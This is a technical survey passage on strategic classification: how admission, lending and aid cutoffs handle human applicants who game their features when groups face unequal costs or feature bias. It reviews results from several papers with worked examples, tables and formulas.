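A university that cares about accuracy has a reason to raise its cutoff, because a higher cutoff offsets gaming. Milli and colleagues analyse this for rules that accept everyone whose likelihood of being qualified is above a cutoff. The most accurate cutoff would be 0.5 if nobody responded to the rule, and it is at least 0.5 when people do. As the cutoff rises from 0.5 to the most accurate cutoff when people respond, accuracy and the social burden each rise or stay the same. Raising it further can only leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it, and people face higher costs for no benefit to the decision-maker.

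Earlier research mostly studied decision-makers who either ignore gaming or counter it completely. Milli and colleagues argue that something in between will often be better. Their example is an aid organisation after a natural disaster. People who need help may find it very hard to change their features, so a demanding rule would be cruel, but people who game a lenient rule take money that others need. In other cases, the decision-maker could drop a feature altogether. For example, a university might stop requiring a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it hardly improves admissions.

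A decision-maker who moves first and allows for how people will react can choose the most accurate cutoff. In a Nash equilibrium, the cutoff only has to be a best reply to the features people present after reacting. Under mild conditions, the Nash cutoffs form a range with the most accurate cutoff at the top, and the others carry a lower social burden. Milli and colleagues see this as a point in favour of Nash equilibria. When the groups' costs differ by a constant multiple, the formula above shows that lower cutoffs also reduce the gap between the groups.

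### The same pattern from feature bias

A growing burden gap does not show that costs differ. Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for two groups with the same cost function, when qualified members of one group have features that make them look less likely to be qualified. They give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers, so a rule based on errors will rate these careful applicants too low.

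Let l be the likelihood of being qualified that a person's features suggest, and let F_a(l) and F_b(l) be the shares of the qualified in each group who fall below l. Feature bias against group b means that F_b(l) is larger than F_a(l) for every l between 0 and 1. Let s(l, τ) be the rate at which the required cost falls as a person's starting point rises. Integrating the average cost by parts gives

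gap(τ) = ∫ s(l, τ) [F_b(l) − F_a(l)] dl, for l from 0 to τ.

Both factors are positive, so the gap is positive. A higher cutoff adds to the gap by lengthening the range of the integral, but it can also change s. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, which Milli and colleagues call the likelihood condition: a slightly better starting point must reduce the cost of reaching the cutoff by at least as much when the cutoff is high as when it is low. Straight-line costs satisfy this condition, as do differentiable separable costs and costs that depend only on distance and rise more steeply as distance grows.

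When the cost of moving flattens with distance, raising the cutoff can shrink the gap between groups. Suppose, for simplicity, that all qualified members of one group start at 0.5, all those of the other start at 0.4, and moving a distance d costs √d. At a cutoff of 0.6, the required costs are 0.32 and 0.45, a gap of 0.13. At 0.9, they are 0.63 and 0.71, a gap of 0.07. The group that starts lower is still worse off, but its extra 0.1 of distance adds less to the cost when both groups have further to move. If the groups instead had the same starting points and one group's cost were a constant multiple of the other's, the gap would still grow with the cutoff, even with this flattening cost, because the result for unequal costs does not need the likelihood condition.

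The two sources of disadvantage can also reinforce each other. Suppose starting scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.8 in another, people are qualified from 0.5 upwards, and the cutoff is 0.7. If the cost is 4 per unit for both groups, their burdens are 0.16 and 0.27, and the gap of 0.11 comes from features alone. If both groups had the first group's scores but the second group's cost were 8 per unit, the gap would be 0.16, from costs alone. With both differences, the gap is 0.37, which is 0.11 more than the sum of the two separate gaps, because the second group's higher unit cost applies to a longer average distance. Neither difference produces this extra 0.11 by itself, so the percentage of the gap attributed to costs depends on how one divides the extra amount between them.

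### The credit score study

Milli and colleagues illustrate both results with 301,536 American credit scores from the credit bureau TransUnion, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They compare white and Black borrowers. A borrower counts as qualified unless she fell at least 90 days behind on some account in the following 18 to 24 months. A lender accepts everyone above a cutoff score. Lenders typically offer their best rates at scores of about 58 and above.

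In the first exercise, raising a score by a point costs both groups the same amount, α. As the cutoff rises from 0 to 100, the social burden gap between Black and white borrowers who repaid their loans keeps growing, and it grows faster when α is larger. Since there is no cost-function bias, the gap comes entirely from the lower scores of Black borrowers who repaid.

The second exercise adds a cost difference, so that a point costs white borrowers α and Black borrowers κα. The gap again grows throughout, and more steeply for larger κ, even at moderate values. Milli and colleagues assumed these values of κ and did not estimate them.

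Because costs are linear, a formula shows which part of the result is data and which is assumption. Let m_a(τ) and m_b(τ) be the average number of points by which white and Black borrowers who repaid fall short of the cutoff, counting those above it as zero. Then

gap(τ) = α [κ m_b(τ) − m_a(τ)].

m_a and m_b come from the scores, while the researchers choose α and κ. Once the scores show feature bias, any κ of 1 or more produces a growing gap, and a larger κ necessarily produces a larger one. The study therefore shows how much a given cost difference would matter on realistic score distributions, but gives no evidence that such a difference exists. It also does not test the theorem about unequal costs, which assumes that the groups have equal feature distributions. Milli and colleagues say that their theorems do not strictly cover a case with both kinds of disadvantage.

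### A mismatch between a definition and its proofs

Keswani and Celis define "social burden" differently, as the average cost of moving to one's best response, and attribute this definition to Milli and colleagues. This measures what people actually spend, so those who give up would count as zero. But in their proofs, they add up the cost of reaching the cutoff for everyone who starts below it. They justify this by saying that moving to the cutoff maximises a person's utility, which is true only for people for whom reaching it is worth the cost.

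The gaps they report between groups are too large to be differences in spending, which confirms that they computed the required cost. In their model, acceptance is worth 1, so nobody's best response costs more than 1, and the difference between two groups' average spending must lie between −1 and 1. In their credit score experiment, where each point costs 1, they report gaps from −12 to 30 among rules with nearly equal selection rates. In their census data experiment, where they assume that updates cost Black people twice as much, the gap is 2.23 for a rule with no fairness constraint.

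Their bounds on the gap therefore hold if "burden" means required cost, as it does for Milli and colleagues, but they do not limit the difference in what the groups spend. In the running example with a cutoff of 0.7, the gap in required cost and the gap in spending have opposite signs. The reported figures also cover everyone in each group, whereas Milli and colleagues count only people who repaid. Keswani and Celis do allow for other choices, and note that for a tool that predicts reoffending, the most relevant people may be those it wrongly rates as high-risk.

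### Measuring effort by rank

Other researchers have proposed comparing groups by effort without starting from a price. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* offers three such measures:

- Bounded-effort unfairness compares the average reward that members of each group can gain with a fixed amount of effort.
- Threshold-reward unfairness compares the average effort they need for a fixed gain in reward.
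- Effort-reward unfairness compares the largest average gain they can achieve after subtracting effort.

The second measure resembles the social burden, and the third resembles the payoff measure that Milli and colleagues set aside. If effort means update cost, all three measures reflect a pure cost difference. The figures below are for qualified applicants in the running example who start below a cutoff of 0.7.

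| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who can get in for a cost of 0.4 or less | 50% | 25% |
| Average cost of getting in | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average gain after subtracting cost | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The paper, however, measures effort by how far a person rises in the ranking of her own group, averaged over features, rather than by update cost. In the running example, both groups have the same spread of scores, so an applicant from either group who goes from 0.6 to 0.7 overtakes a tenth of her group. The effort is equal, although the update cost is 0.4 for one applicant and 0.8 for the other. The general formula can account for a cost difference through a fixed effort for making any change and a weight for each feature, both of which can vary by group. But the paper sets all the weights to 1, so with identical distributions only the fixed effort could reflect one group's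 higher costs.

Its data come from 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, and its models predict a final grade between 0 and 20. It compares male and female students, and assumes that students can change their features only to match the profile of another student in the data. By the threshold-reward measure, the same linear model can be unfair to men, unfair to women, or fair, depending on the target gain. The effort-reward measure avoids this problem because it doesn't use a target.

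The paper also compares two linear models with almost the same average error (2.03 and 2.05 grade points) but different effort-reward unfairness (0.04 and 0.53). The second model also uses features that students cannot change, such as their parents' education, and its training penalises large weights much more heavily. One reason for the difference in unfairness is that the second model gives study time about a quarter of the weight that the first does, so extra study raises the predicted grade less. Comparing prediction errors between groups would miss this difference in what effort can achieve. The difference comes from the choice of model and the students' features, not from one group facing a higher cost for the same change.

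### Measuring effort by distance to approval

In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) apply a similar idea to mortgages. They measure a rejected applicant's effort as the smallest weighted change in features that would lead to approval. A rule satisfies effort parity if the average effort of rejected applicants is the same for women and men. In one version, applicants change each feature separately. In a causal version, changing one feature also affects others, as when a smaller loan lowers the ratio of debt to property value, and only the changes applicants make directly count as effort.

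This measure differs from the social burden because it averages only over rejected applicants. If a lender rejects 1 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, and every rejected applicant is equally far from approval, effort parity holds. But if the rejected applicants were qualified, the social burden would be much heavier on the second group, because its average includes qualified people who need no change and counts them as zero.

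Fang and colleagues linked two sets of American records for loans made in 2018, one with borrowers' gender and one with their repayment history. This left 9,195 borrowers, 3,794 of them women. Women and men repaid at nearly identical rates, 93.1 and 93.2 per cent, and had similar credit scores, but the women had lower incomes and smaller loans. All of these borrowers had received a mortgage, so "rejected" means that a model trained on the data would have turned them down. The study does not observe anyone who had to improve an application after a real refusal. The model was right about 72 per cent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 93 per cent of the time, so most of the borrowers it rejected must have repaid their loans.

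The researchers trained models to meet three standard fairness criteria, one of which is equal approval rates. Under all three, they found that rejected women tended to be further from approval than rejected men. The size of the difference is not firmly established. With equal approval rates, the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions of effort averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093. This statistic can't be negative, so random variation alone makes it positive in a finite sample.

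Adding a penalty during training for unequal effort reduced the gap by up to 60 per cent in the version with separate changes, with almost no loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. In the causal version, even the smallest penalty reduced the gap by 91 per cent, but it harmed performance more. The probability that the model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter fell from 0.72 to 0.67, and the lender's expected loss per approved applicant rose by about a fifth.

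These gaps reflect only feature distance, because Fang and colleagues weight each feature by how hard it is to change but use the same weights for women and men. An extra $10,000 of income counts as the same effort for both, even if women have to give up more to earn it. The weights could vary by group, and the paper suggests that applicants might set their own, so the framework could include a difference in difficulty if someone supplied the figures. The causal version would not show this difference by itself. For the type of model used here, causal effort is the simpler effort divided by the same number for every applicant, so under a given model it changes the scale of the gap but not the groups' relative positions.

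The effort score is also a poor measure of cost in money or time. For a rejected applicant with an income of $92,000, the paper lists five plans that would lead to approval, all scoring between 0.159 and 0.160. All five involve finding a co-borrower, but the required increase in income ranges from $7,000 to $99,000. Fang and colleagues treat an effort gap as a reason to look more closely at a rule, not as proof of unfair treatment, since one group may be further from approval for reasons related to repayment.

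Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, compare people who are alike in everything but group. They ask how far a woman would have to raise her credit score to have, say, an 80 per cent chance of a loan, and whether a man with a similar profile would need the same score. They state that they count only the change in the score, not the money or resources needed to achieve it. In the running example, two applicants who start at 0.6 both need another 0.1, so this measure would show no inequality. Because it compares people with the same starting features, it also largely removes feature bias. It can still detect a decision process that requires more of one group than of the other for the same result.

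## Which mistakes a single threshold makes when costs differ

If everyone has the same reach, the university can offset gaming by adding that reach to its cutoff. The two groups in the running example have different reaches, so they need different corrections. Applicants are qualified if their score before gaming is at least 0.5. The university would have to publish a cutoff of 0.75 to admit exactly the qualified members of the lower-cost group, who can gain up to 0.25. For the higher-cost group, whose members can gain up to 0.125, the cutoff would have to be 0.625.

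Suppose the university publishes a threshold of 0.7. Members of the lower-cost group can then get in if they start at 0.45 or above, so the university wrongly accepts those who start between 0.45 and 0.5. Members of the higher-cost group must start at 0.575 or above, so it wrongly rejects those who start between 0.5 and 0.575. A lower-cost applicant who starts at 0.46 can get a place, while a better applicant from the higher-cost group who starts at 0.57 cannot.

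| Published cutoff | Lower-cost group, wrongly accepted | Higher-cost group, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.375 to 0.5 (12.5%) | None |
| 0.65 | 0.4 to 0.5 (10%) | 0.5 to 0.525 (2.5%) |
| 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 to 0.575 (7.5%) |
| 0.75 | None | 0.5 to 0.625 (12.5%) |

For any cutoff σ in this range, the two intervals have lengths 0.75 − σ and σ − 0.625, which add up to 0.125, the difference between the two reaches. Moving the cutoff therefore only exchanges wrong acceptances in one group for wrong rejections in the other. If the groups are the same size, the university misjudges 6.25 per cent of all applicants at every cutoff in this range. At 0.75, its only mistake is to reject a quarter of the qualified applicants in the higher-cost group.

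### The range of sensible cutoffs

Hu and colleagues prove that the same kind of range exists for general cost functions along a single score. Let q_A and q_B be the scores from which members of the lower-cost group A and the higher-cost group B are truly qualified. Nobody spends more than 1, the value of a place. A member of A who starts at q_A can therefore reach scores up to σ_A, and a member of B who starts at q_B can reach scores up to σ_B, where

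c_A(σ_A) = c_A(q_A) + 1 and c_B(σ_B) = c_B(q_B) + 1.

Anyone who starts lower falls short of these scores, so a cutoff of σ_A classifies everyone in A correctly and a cutoff of σ_B does the same for B.

σ_B is never above σ_A. Suppose first that both groups have the same true level q. Moving from q to σ_B costs a member of B exactly 1. Every upward move costs a member of A at most as much as it costs a member of B, so a member of A who starts at q can get at least as far at a cost of 1. If q_B is instead lower than q_A, σ_B is lower still.

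A university that publishes a cutoff below σ_B admits unqualified people from both groups. Raising the cutoff to σ_B removes some of these mistakes and creates no new ones. Similarly, a university with a cutoff above σ_A turns away qualified people from both groups, and would do better to come down to σ_A. Only cutoffs from σ_B to σ_A are worth considering, however the university weighs the two kinds of mistake. Strictly inside this range, it wrongly accepts the members of A who start just below q_A and wrongly rejects the members of B who start at or just above q_B. Its loss is

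C_FP · p_A · P_A(ℓ_A ≤ x < q_A) + C_FN · p_B · P_B(q_B ≤ x < ℓ_B).

Here C_FP is the penalty for a wrong acceptance and C_FN is the penalty for a wrong rejection. For groups A and B, p_A and p_B are their shares of all applicants, P_A and P_B are their distributions of starting scores, and ℓ_A and ℓ_B are their effective cutoffs.

The argument does not depend on how starting scores are distributed. Feature bias changes how many people start in each error interval, and so which cutoff the university prefers, but it cannot reverse the direction of the mistakes. However, the pattern follows from costs alone only when the true levels are equal. If both groups paid 4 per unit but q_A were 0.5 and q_B were 0.4, the range would run from 0.65 to 0.75, and the same pattern of mistakes would appear without any cost difference. Hu and colleagues also assume that q_B is never above q_A. If q_B were 0.65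 in the running example, σ_B would be 0.775, higher than σ_A, and a cutoff between the two would wrongly reject members of the lower-cost group and wrongly accept members of the other.

### Which cutoff the university prefers

With evenly spread scores, equally sized groups and equal penalties, the university makes the fewest mistakes when the two effective cutoffs are as close together as possible. Hu and colleagues show that, if A's cost is also a fixed fraction of B's, the best threshold depends on whether the cost of each extra point falls or rises higher up the scale. If it falls (a strictly concave cost), the university prefers σ_B, the cutoff that is right for the higher-cost group. If it rises (a strictly convex cost), the university prefers σ_A. With linear costs, as in the running example, the university is indifferent.

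When the university raises its published cutoff σ slightly, a group's effective cutoff ℓ rises by c′(σ)/c′(ℓ) times as much, where c′ is the cost of an extra point. The higher-cost group has the higher effective cutoff. If an extra point costs less at that cutoff, it rises faster than the other group's, so raising σ adds more wrong rejections than it removes wrong acceptances. The table gives invented costs for each case, with applicants in both groups qualified at scores of 0.5 or above.

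| Costs, lower / higher | σ_A | Higher-cost group wrongly rejected at σ_A | σ_B | Lower-cost group wrongly accepted at σ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: 6√x / 12√x | 0.76 | 12.5% | 0.62 | 11.1% |
| Linear: 4x / 8x | 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.625 | 12.5% |
| Convex: 4x² / 8x² | 0.71 | 11.2% | 0.61 | 14.6% |

This is curvature along the score scale, where gaining a point near the top costs more or less than gaining one near the bottom. The quadratic cost λd²/2 depends only on the distance moved, d, so each group's reach is the same from every starting score. The two error intervals again have a constant total length, so the university is indifferent.

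Unequal group sizes can easily outweigh these differences. If the lower-cost group makes up 60 per cent of applicants in the linear case, the university should choose 0.75, and it will make mistakes only by rejecting qualified people from the smaller group. If the higher-cost group makes up 60 per cent, the university should choose 0.625 in the linear case and switch to σ_B even in the convex case. Doubling the penalty for wrong rejections would also move the threshold to 0.625 in the linear case.

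In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) prove a related result for scores with a bell-shaped distribution and a chance of being qualified that rises gradually with the score. They assume that two groups differ in cost but not in scores or qualifications, and that the groups' reaches differ by at most one standard deviation of the scores. The most accurate common cutoff is then less accurate for the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower. Braverman and Garg call this a disadvantage in both cases, but comparing accuracy alone hides the fact that a small group with high costs loses places that its qualified members should have, while one with low costs gains places for members who are probably unqualified.

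### Rules with several features

When a rule uses several features, an applicant can reach many combinations of them at a cost of at most 1. With two features and linear costs, these combinations fill a triangle with a corner at her starting point and a side of length 1/c_i along each feature i. Changing any feature costs a member of B at least as much as it costs a member of A, so her triangle lies inside that of a member of A with the same starting features.

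Hu and colleagues use this to build a perfect rule for each group. It keeps the weights that determine who is truly qualified and raises the cutoff by the group's reach in the weighted total. They then prove that any rule worth considering accepts every qualified member of A and rejects every unqualified member of B. Suppose a university's rule rejects some qualified members of A. The university would do better to also accept everything that A's perfect rule accepts. This admits the qualified members of A who were left out. It adds no unqualified member of A, because A's perfect rule admits none, and no unqualified member of B, because any features that pass A's perfect rule also pass B's perfect rule, which is more lenient. A similar argument covers unqualified members of B.

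In the earlier example of a test and coursework, the reach in the weighted total was 0.5 for the lower-cost group and 0.25 for the higher-cost group. Suppose applicants are qualified if their starting total is at least 1.5. Leaving aside people near the top of a feature's scale, the perfect cutoff is 2.0 for the lower-cost group and 1.75 for the higher-cost group. If the university uses a cutoff of 1.9 for everyone, it wrongly accepts members of the lower-cost group who start between 1.4 and 1.5 and wrongly rejects members of the higher-cost group who start between 1.5 and 1.65.

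The extended rule in the proof need not be a weighted sum with a cutoff. A university that has to publish such a sum, and gets the weights wrong, may still make the mistakes that the theorem rules out. The proof also fails if each group has lower costs on some features, because neither triangle lies inside the other. The university could then favour either group, depending on the weights it chose.

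### When some mistakes are worse than others

Hu and colleagues count every wrong acceptance the same, whether the applicant was nearly qualified or far from it. Bong weighs each mistake by how much a person gains or loses from taking part in a programme, such as the subsidised credit-building scheme mentioned earlier. An agency uses people's features to estimate their expected benefit and admits everyone whose estimate is at least k. Ideally it would admit everyone with a benefit of zero or more. People want to take part even if the programme would harm them, and they can change the features used in the estimate without changing their actual benefit.

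With quadratic costs, each group has a fixed reach ρ, measured in units of estimated benefit, and an effective cutoff of k − ρ. Bong considers three possible aims for the agency: maximising the total benefit, excluding everyone the programme would harm, or minimising the largest loss of any group. A group's loss is the average benefit it would get under ideal admission minus what it gets under the actual rule.

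If all groups have the same reach, k = ρ achieves all three aims because it admits exactly the people who benefit. This holds even if the groups differ in their features or benefits. When reaches differ, the aims lead to different cutoffs. The lowest cutoff that excludes everyone who would be harmed is the largest reach of any group, so the group that moves most easily determines how strict the rule must be for everyone. Bong gives an example with reaches of 0.90 and 0.35. The safe cutoff is 0.90, which gives the higher-cost group an effective cutoff of 0.55 and excludes its members whose benefit is positive but below 0.55.

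No common cutoff can bring every group's effective cutoff to zero. The largest error in an effective cutoff is at least half the difference between the largest and smallest reaches, which is 0.275 here. The agency achieves this minimum by setting k = 0.625, which gives effective cutoffs of −0.275 and 0.275. This choice may not minimise the largest group loss, because an error in a group's cutoff harms nobody if no one in the group has a benefit between zero and the group's effective cutoff.

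For total benefit, the agency has to balance losses at the margin. At the best cutoff,

Σ p_z (k − ρ_z) f_z(k − ρ_z) = 0,

where p_z is a group's share of the population and f_z is the density of its benefits at its effective cutoff. If these densities are equal, the best cutoff is the average reach, weighted by group size. The same reasoning breaks the tie in the running example. Suppose the harm from a mistake is proportional to how far the applicant's starting score is from 0.5. Every cutoff between 0.625 and 0.75 still produces the same number of mistakes, but the harm is smallest at 0.6875, where it is half as great as at either end.

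Bong simulates three groups that make up 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the population and have reaches of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The agency knows these reaches but has to estimate benefits from 6,000 observations. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with harm and missed benefit averaged over the whole population.

| Rule | Cutoff | Total benefit | Harm | Missed benefit | Largest group loss | Share admitted |
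|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 86.7% |
| Highest benefit | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 52.3% |
| Safe | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 45.4% |
| Smallest largest loss | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 60.2% |
| Separate cutoffs | Varies | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 52.6% |

Moving from the cutoff with the highest total benefit to the safe cutoff lowers the total by less than 1 per cent but raises the largest loss to any group by two thirds. The total is therefore a poor guide to how a small higher-cost group fares. Separate cutoffs remove nearly all the losses, so the losses under the best common cutoffs come almost entirely from unequal reaches. Their size still depends on how benefits are distributed in each group.

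In a further simulation, the agency must also estimate a range for each group's reach, using 1,200 observed responses in total. Average loss falls from 0.128 without a correction to 0.012 when the agency uses the midpoint of each range. Using the upper end instead reduces harm from 0.0036 to 0.0004 but raises missed benefit from 0.008 to 0.016. Some harm remains because the agency may misjudge whether a person benefits at all.

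### If costs are unknown or people respond imperfectly

The mistakes follow the one-sided pattern only if the university knows roughly how far each group can move. Suppose it believes that the groups' costs in the running example are 3 and 6 per unit, when they are actually 4 and 8. It would calculate that the threshold should lie between 0.667 and 0.833, and might publish 0.8. The true effective cutoffs would then be 0.55 and 0.675, so the university would reject 5 per cent of the lower-cost group and 17.5 per cent of the other even though they are qualified. The effective cutoffs would still differ by 0.125, because that difference depends on people's actual reaches and not on the university's beliefs.

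Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for any error in the assumed costs there is a population in which a rule that would be perfect under those costs does no better than chance under the true ones. They construct the population to make the error as harmful as possible, so the theorem does not describe a typical case. They propose specifying a set of plausible costs and choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case classification error over that set.

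*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) lets each person have her own set of possible changes, unknown to the decision-maker. The decision-maker therefore cannot calculate the best rule in advance and has to learn from repeated rounds, which does little for people wrongly rejected in the early ones. Costs can also respond to the rule. In an experiment with 10,000 simulated people, Alhanouti and colleagues found that a decision-maker who anticipated this could make later manipulation more costly and classify more accurately than one who ignored it. The range of sensible cutoffs would then shift with the university's choices.

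Some applicants may also fail to prepare when it would benefit them. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 and only half of the applicants who would benefit from preparing do so. In the lower-cost group, the university now wrongly accepts 2.5 per cent and wrongly rejects 10 per cent. In the higher-cost group, it wrongly rejects 13.75 per cent. The mistakes in the lower-cost group no longer all favour the applicants, although that group still does better overall.

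If preparation also makes people more qualified, some of these acceptances are not mistakes. For a single group with a linear cost, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best cutoff then lies between the one that would be right if nobody responded and the one that offsets pure gaming. In the running example, the best cutoff is between 0.5 and 0.75 for the lower-cost group and between 0.5 and 0.625 for the higher-cost group. These ranges overlap, so we cannot say which group needs the higher cutoff without knowing how much each improves.

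### If the university can treat the groups differently

The university in the running example would make no mistakes with separate cutoffs of 0.75 for the lower-cost group and 0.625 for the higher-cost group, although the law may not allow them. Qualified members of the lower-cost group would then incur an average cost of 0.25 to get in, compared with 0.125 in the higher-cost group, because they would face a higher cutoff and have further to move. Braverman and Garg find a similar reversal in a broader setting. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the costs that qualified people incur, and show that if each group has its own best rule, efficiency is at least as high for a group with higher costs as for an otherwise identical group with lower costs. High costs are a handicap under a common rule that ignores them, even though they protect against gaming when the rule takes them into account.

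A university that has to use one rule can still choose a different aim, such as minimising the highest error rate of any group. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* gives a method for this. When each group has its own separable cost, the method reduces the problem to one dimension per group, however many features there are, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. In the running example, this aim leads to a cutoff of 0.6875, which misclassifies about 6.25 per cent of each group. The groups are still treated unequally, because all the mistakes in one group are acceptances and all those in the other are rejections.

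The university might also leave some cases undecided and interview those applicants. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models decision-makers who can do this at a fixed cost, and finds that they abstain more when people manipulate their features. The model has a single manipulation cost. With two groups, it matters whom the university interviews. At a cutoff of 0.7, the wrongly accepted members of the lower-cost group all present a score of exactly 0.7. The wrongly rejected members of the other group do not move, so they present scores from 0.5 to 0.575. Nobody else presents those scores, since members of the lower-cost group who started there have moved up to 0.7. The university could therefore use the scores to identify exactly which applicants it had wrongly rejected. But if it announced that it would accept these scores, members of the lower-cost group who start below 0.5 would aim for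 them.

### Random rules and noisy scores

A published cutoff rewards gaming because a small increase in score can change the chance of acceptance from 0 to 1. Braverman and Garg study rules under which this chance rises gradually. If it never rises faster than the cost of a higher score, nobody gains by raising their score. In their simplest example, half the population has a score of 1 and is unqualified, half has a score of 2 and is qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Every deterministic rule ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it gets half the cases right. Under a rule that always accepts a score of 2 and accepts a score of 1 half the time, nobody moves, and 75 per cent of decisions are right in expectation.

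In the running example, the chance of acceptance can rise by at most 4 per unit of score without giving the lower-cost group a reason to move. The university could let it rise evenly from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at 0.625. At this slope, the lower-cost group is indifferent to moving, and with a slightly gentler slope it would prefer to stay put. The expected error rate is then 6.25 per cent in each group. The university makes as many mistakes in total as with a fixed cutoff, but applicants don't change their scores and the groups fare equally. If the lower-cost group's cost stayed at 4 per unit, the random rule would be more accurate than any fixed cutoff when the cost ratio was above two, and less accurate when it was below two.

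For a single feature and a wide class of costs, Braverman and Garg prove that some rule of this kind, under which nobody moves, achieves the highest possible efficiency. But once applicants have presented their true scores, the university has a reason to break its promise, because it can make fewer mistakes by accepting everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Braverman and Garg show that whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed rule, the decision-maker would gain by departing from the random rule. They add that the law may require the same decision for applicants with identical features, and that if many colleges use random rules, an applicant's overall chances depend on how many colleges there are.

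In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) extend the idea to arbitrary features and types of rule. The best random mixture is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, since a fixed rule is a mixture with only one component. In one artificial example, unqualified people sit between two clusters of qualified people. Unqualified people can game any single cutoff, and the best cutoff has an error rate of 0.61. Mixing two rules that face in opposite directions reduces this to 0.50, because people in the middle can satisfy only one of them. On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming costs were in an intermediate range. Geary and Gouk assume one cost function for everyone, so their results do not show how mixing affects the gap between groups.

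Randomizing the cutoff can deter gaming only if people must respond before they know which cutoff applies to them. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, people respond after the cutoff is drawn. Randomizing is instead meant to avoid the jump at a fixed effective cutoff, where one applicant spends almost the full value of a place and gets in while a nearly identical applicant spends nothing and stays out. Drawing the cutoff from a spread-out distribution makes people's expected costs and chances of admission vary smoothly with their starting features. But for each draw, the two groups' effective cutoffs stay just as far apart. If the university in the running example drew a cutoff uniformly between 0.625 and 0.75 and announced it, it would on average still wrongly accept 6.25 per cent of the lower-cost group and wrongly reject 6.25 per cent of the other.

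One experiment used 5,000 simulated borrowers, based on the credit scores of Black and white Americans. It measured how differently similar people were treated, relative to the difference in their features. With the random cutoff, the largest such ratio fell from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. The gap between the groups' selection rates stayed at about 36 percentage points. Both groups had the same cost function, so this gap comes from feature bias.

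Braverman and Garg propose noisy scores to avoid the problem of broken promises. An applicant can raise her expected score, but luck also affects the result. The university uses a fixed cutoff, and the noise makes each applicant's chance of acceptance rise gradually with her effort. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, an extra unit of expected score raises this chance by at most 1/(s√(2π)). If that is no more than the lower-cost group's cost per unit, nobody in either group gains by preparing. In their model, the most accurate cutoff then treats both groups equally, and the university has no reason to depart from it.

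For the running example, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 would be enough. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the noisy score, the university would misjudge about 8 per cent of each group, compared with 6.25 per cent of all applicants under a fixed cutoff without noise. The noise makes the error rates equal but reduces accuracy somewhat. Braverman and Garg also give a case in which noise improves both equality and accuracy, but in that case one group's costs are ten times the other's. The noise must be the same for both groups, or it introduces a new difference between them.

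## How partial knowledge of the rule changes the effect of unequal costs

The university in the running example publishes its cutoff, so applicants know exactly how far they are from it. Many real rules are less open. Credit-scoring companies reveal which features they use and roughly how much each one counts, but not how they calculate them. People then respond to what they think the rule is. If two groups share the same mistaken beliefs, the lower-cost group can lose more, because its members change their features more in response to those beliefs.

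### Taking a noisy description at face value

Avasarala and colleagues study this in the model described earlier, with a linear score, no cutoff and quadratic costs. The true weights are w, but each person sees only

S = w + σZ,

where Z contains an independent, normally distributed error for each feature, and σ sets the size of the errors. The decision-maker chooses σ by deciding how much to disclose, and σ = 0 means full disclosure. As before, A₁ and A₂ are the cost matrices of the lower-cost and higher-cost groups.

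Some people take the signal at face value. They change their features by A⁻¹S instead of A⁻¹w. The errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they cancel out in the average score gain. The gap between the groups' score gains is the same at every noise level:

wᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)w.

The errors do not cancel out in the cost, which depends on the square of the change. A group's average cost is ½[wᵀA⁻¹w + σ² tr(A⁻¹)], where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Subtracting costs from score gains gives the gap in net benefit:

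½[wᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)w − σ²(tr A₁⁻¹ − tr A₂⁻¹)].

(The paper's definition of net benefit omits the ½ in the cost, but its theorem includes it.)

The gap in average score gains therefore stays at 0.417 in the paper's earlier example, where the weights are 1 and 0.5 and the diagonal costs are 2 and 1 for the lower-cost group and 4 and 3 for the higher-cost group. Each cell below gives the lower-cost group's average first.

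| Noise σ | Cost | Net benefit | Gap in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 / 0.167 | 0.375 / 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 / 0.240 | 0.188 / 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 0.67 | 0.716 / 0.299 | 0.034 / 0.034 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.125 / 0.458 | −0.375 / −0.125 | −0.250 |

Suppose the signal overstates the first weight by 0.4. Members of the lower-cost group then raise that feature by an extra 0.2, and members of the higher-cost group by an extra 0.1. An equal understatement reduces their changes by the same amounts. Averaged over the two errors, the score gain is unchanged, but the lower-cost group's cost rises by 0.04 and the other group's by 0.02. As noise increases, this added cost and the lower-cost group's disadvantage both grow without limit.

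Avasarala and colleagues describe the noise level that closes the gap as optimal for fairness, but acknowledge that both groups do best under full disclosure. In the example, closing the gap greatly reduces both groups' net benefit. At a noise level of 0.67, the lower-cost group has lost nine tenths of its net benefit and the higher-cost group four fifths.

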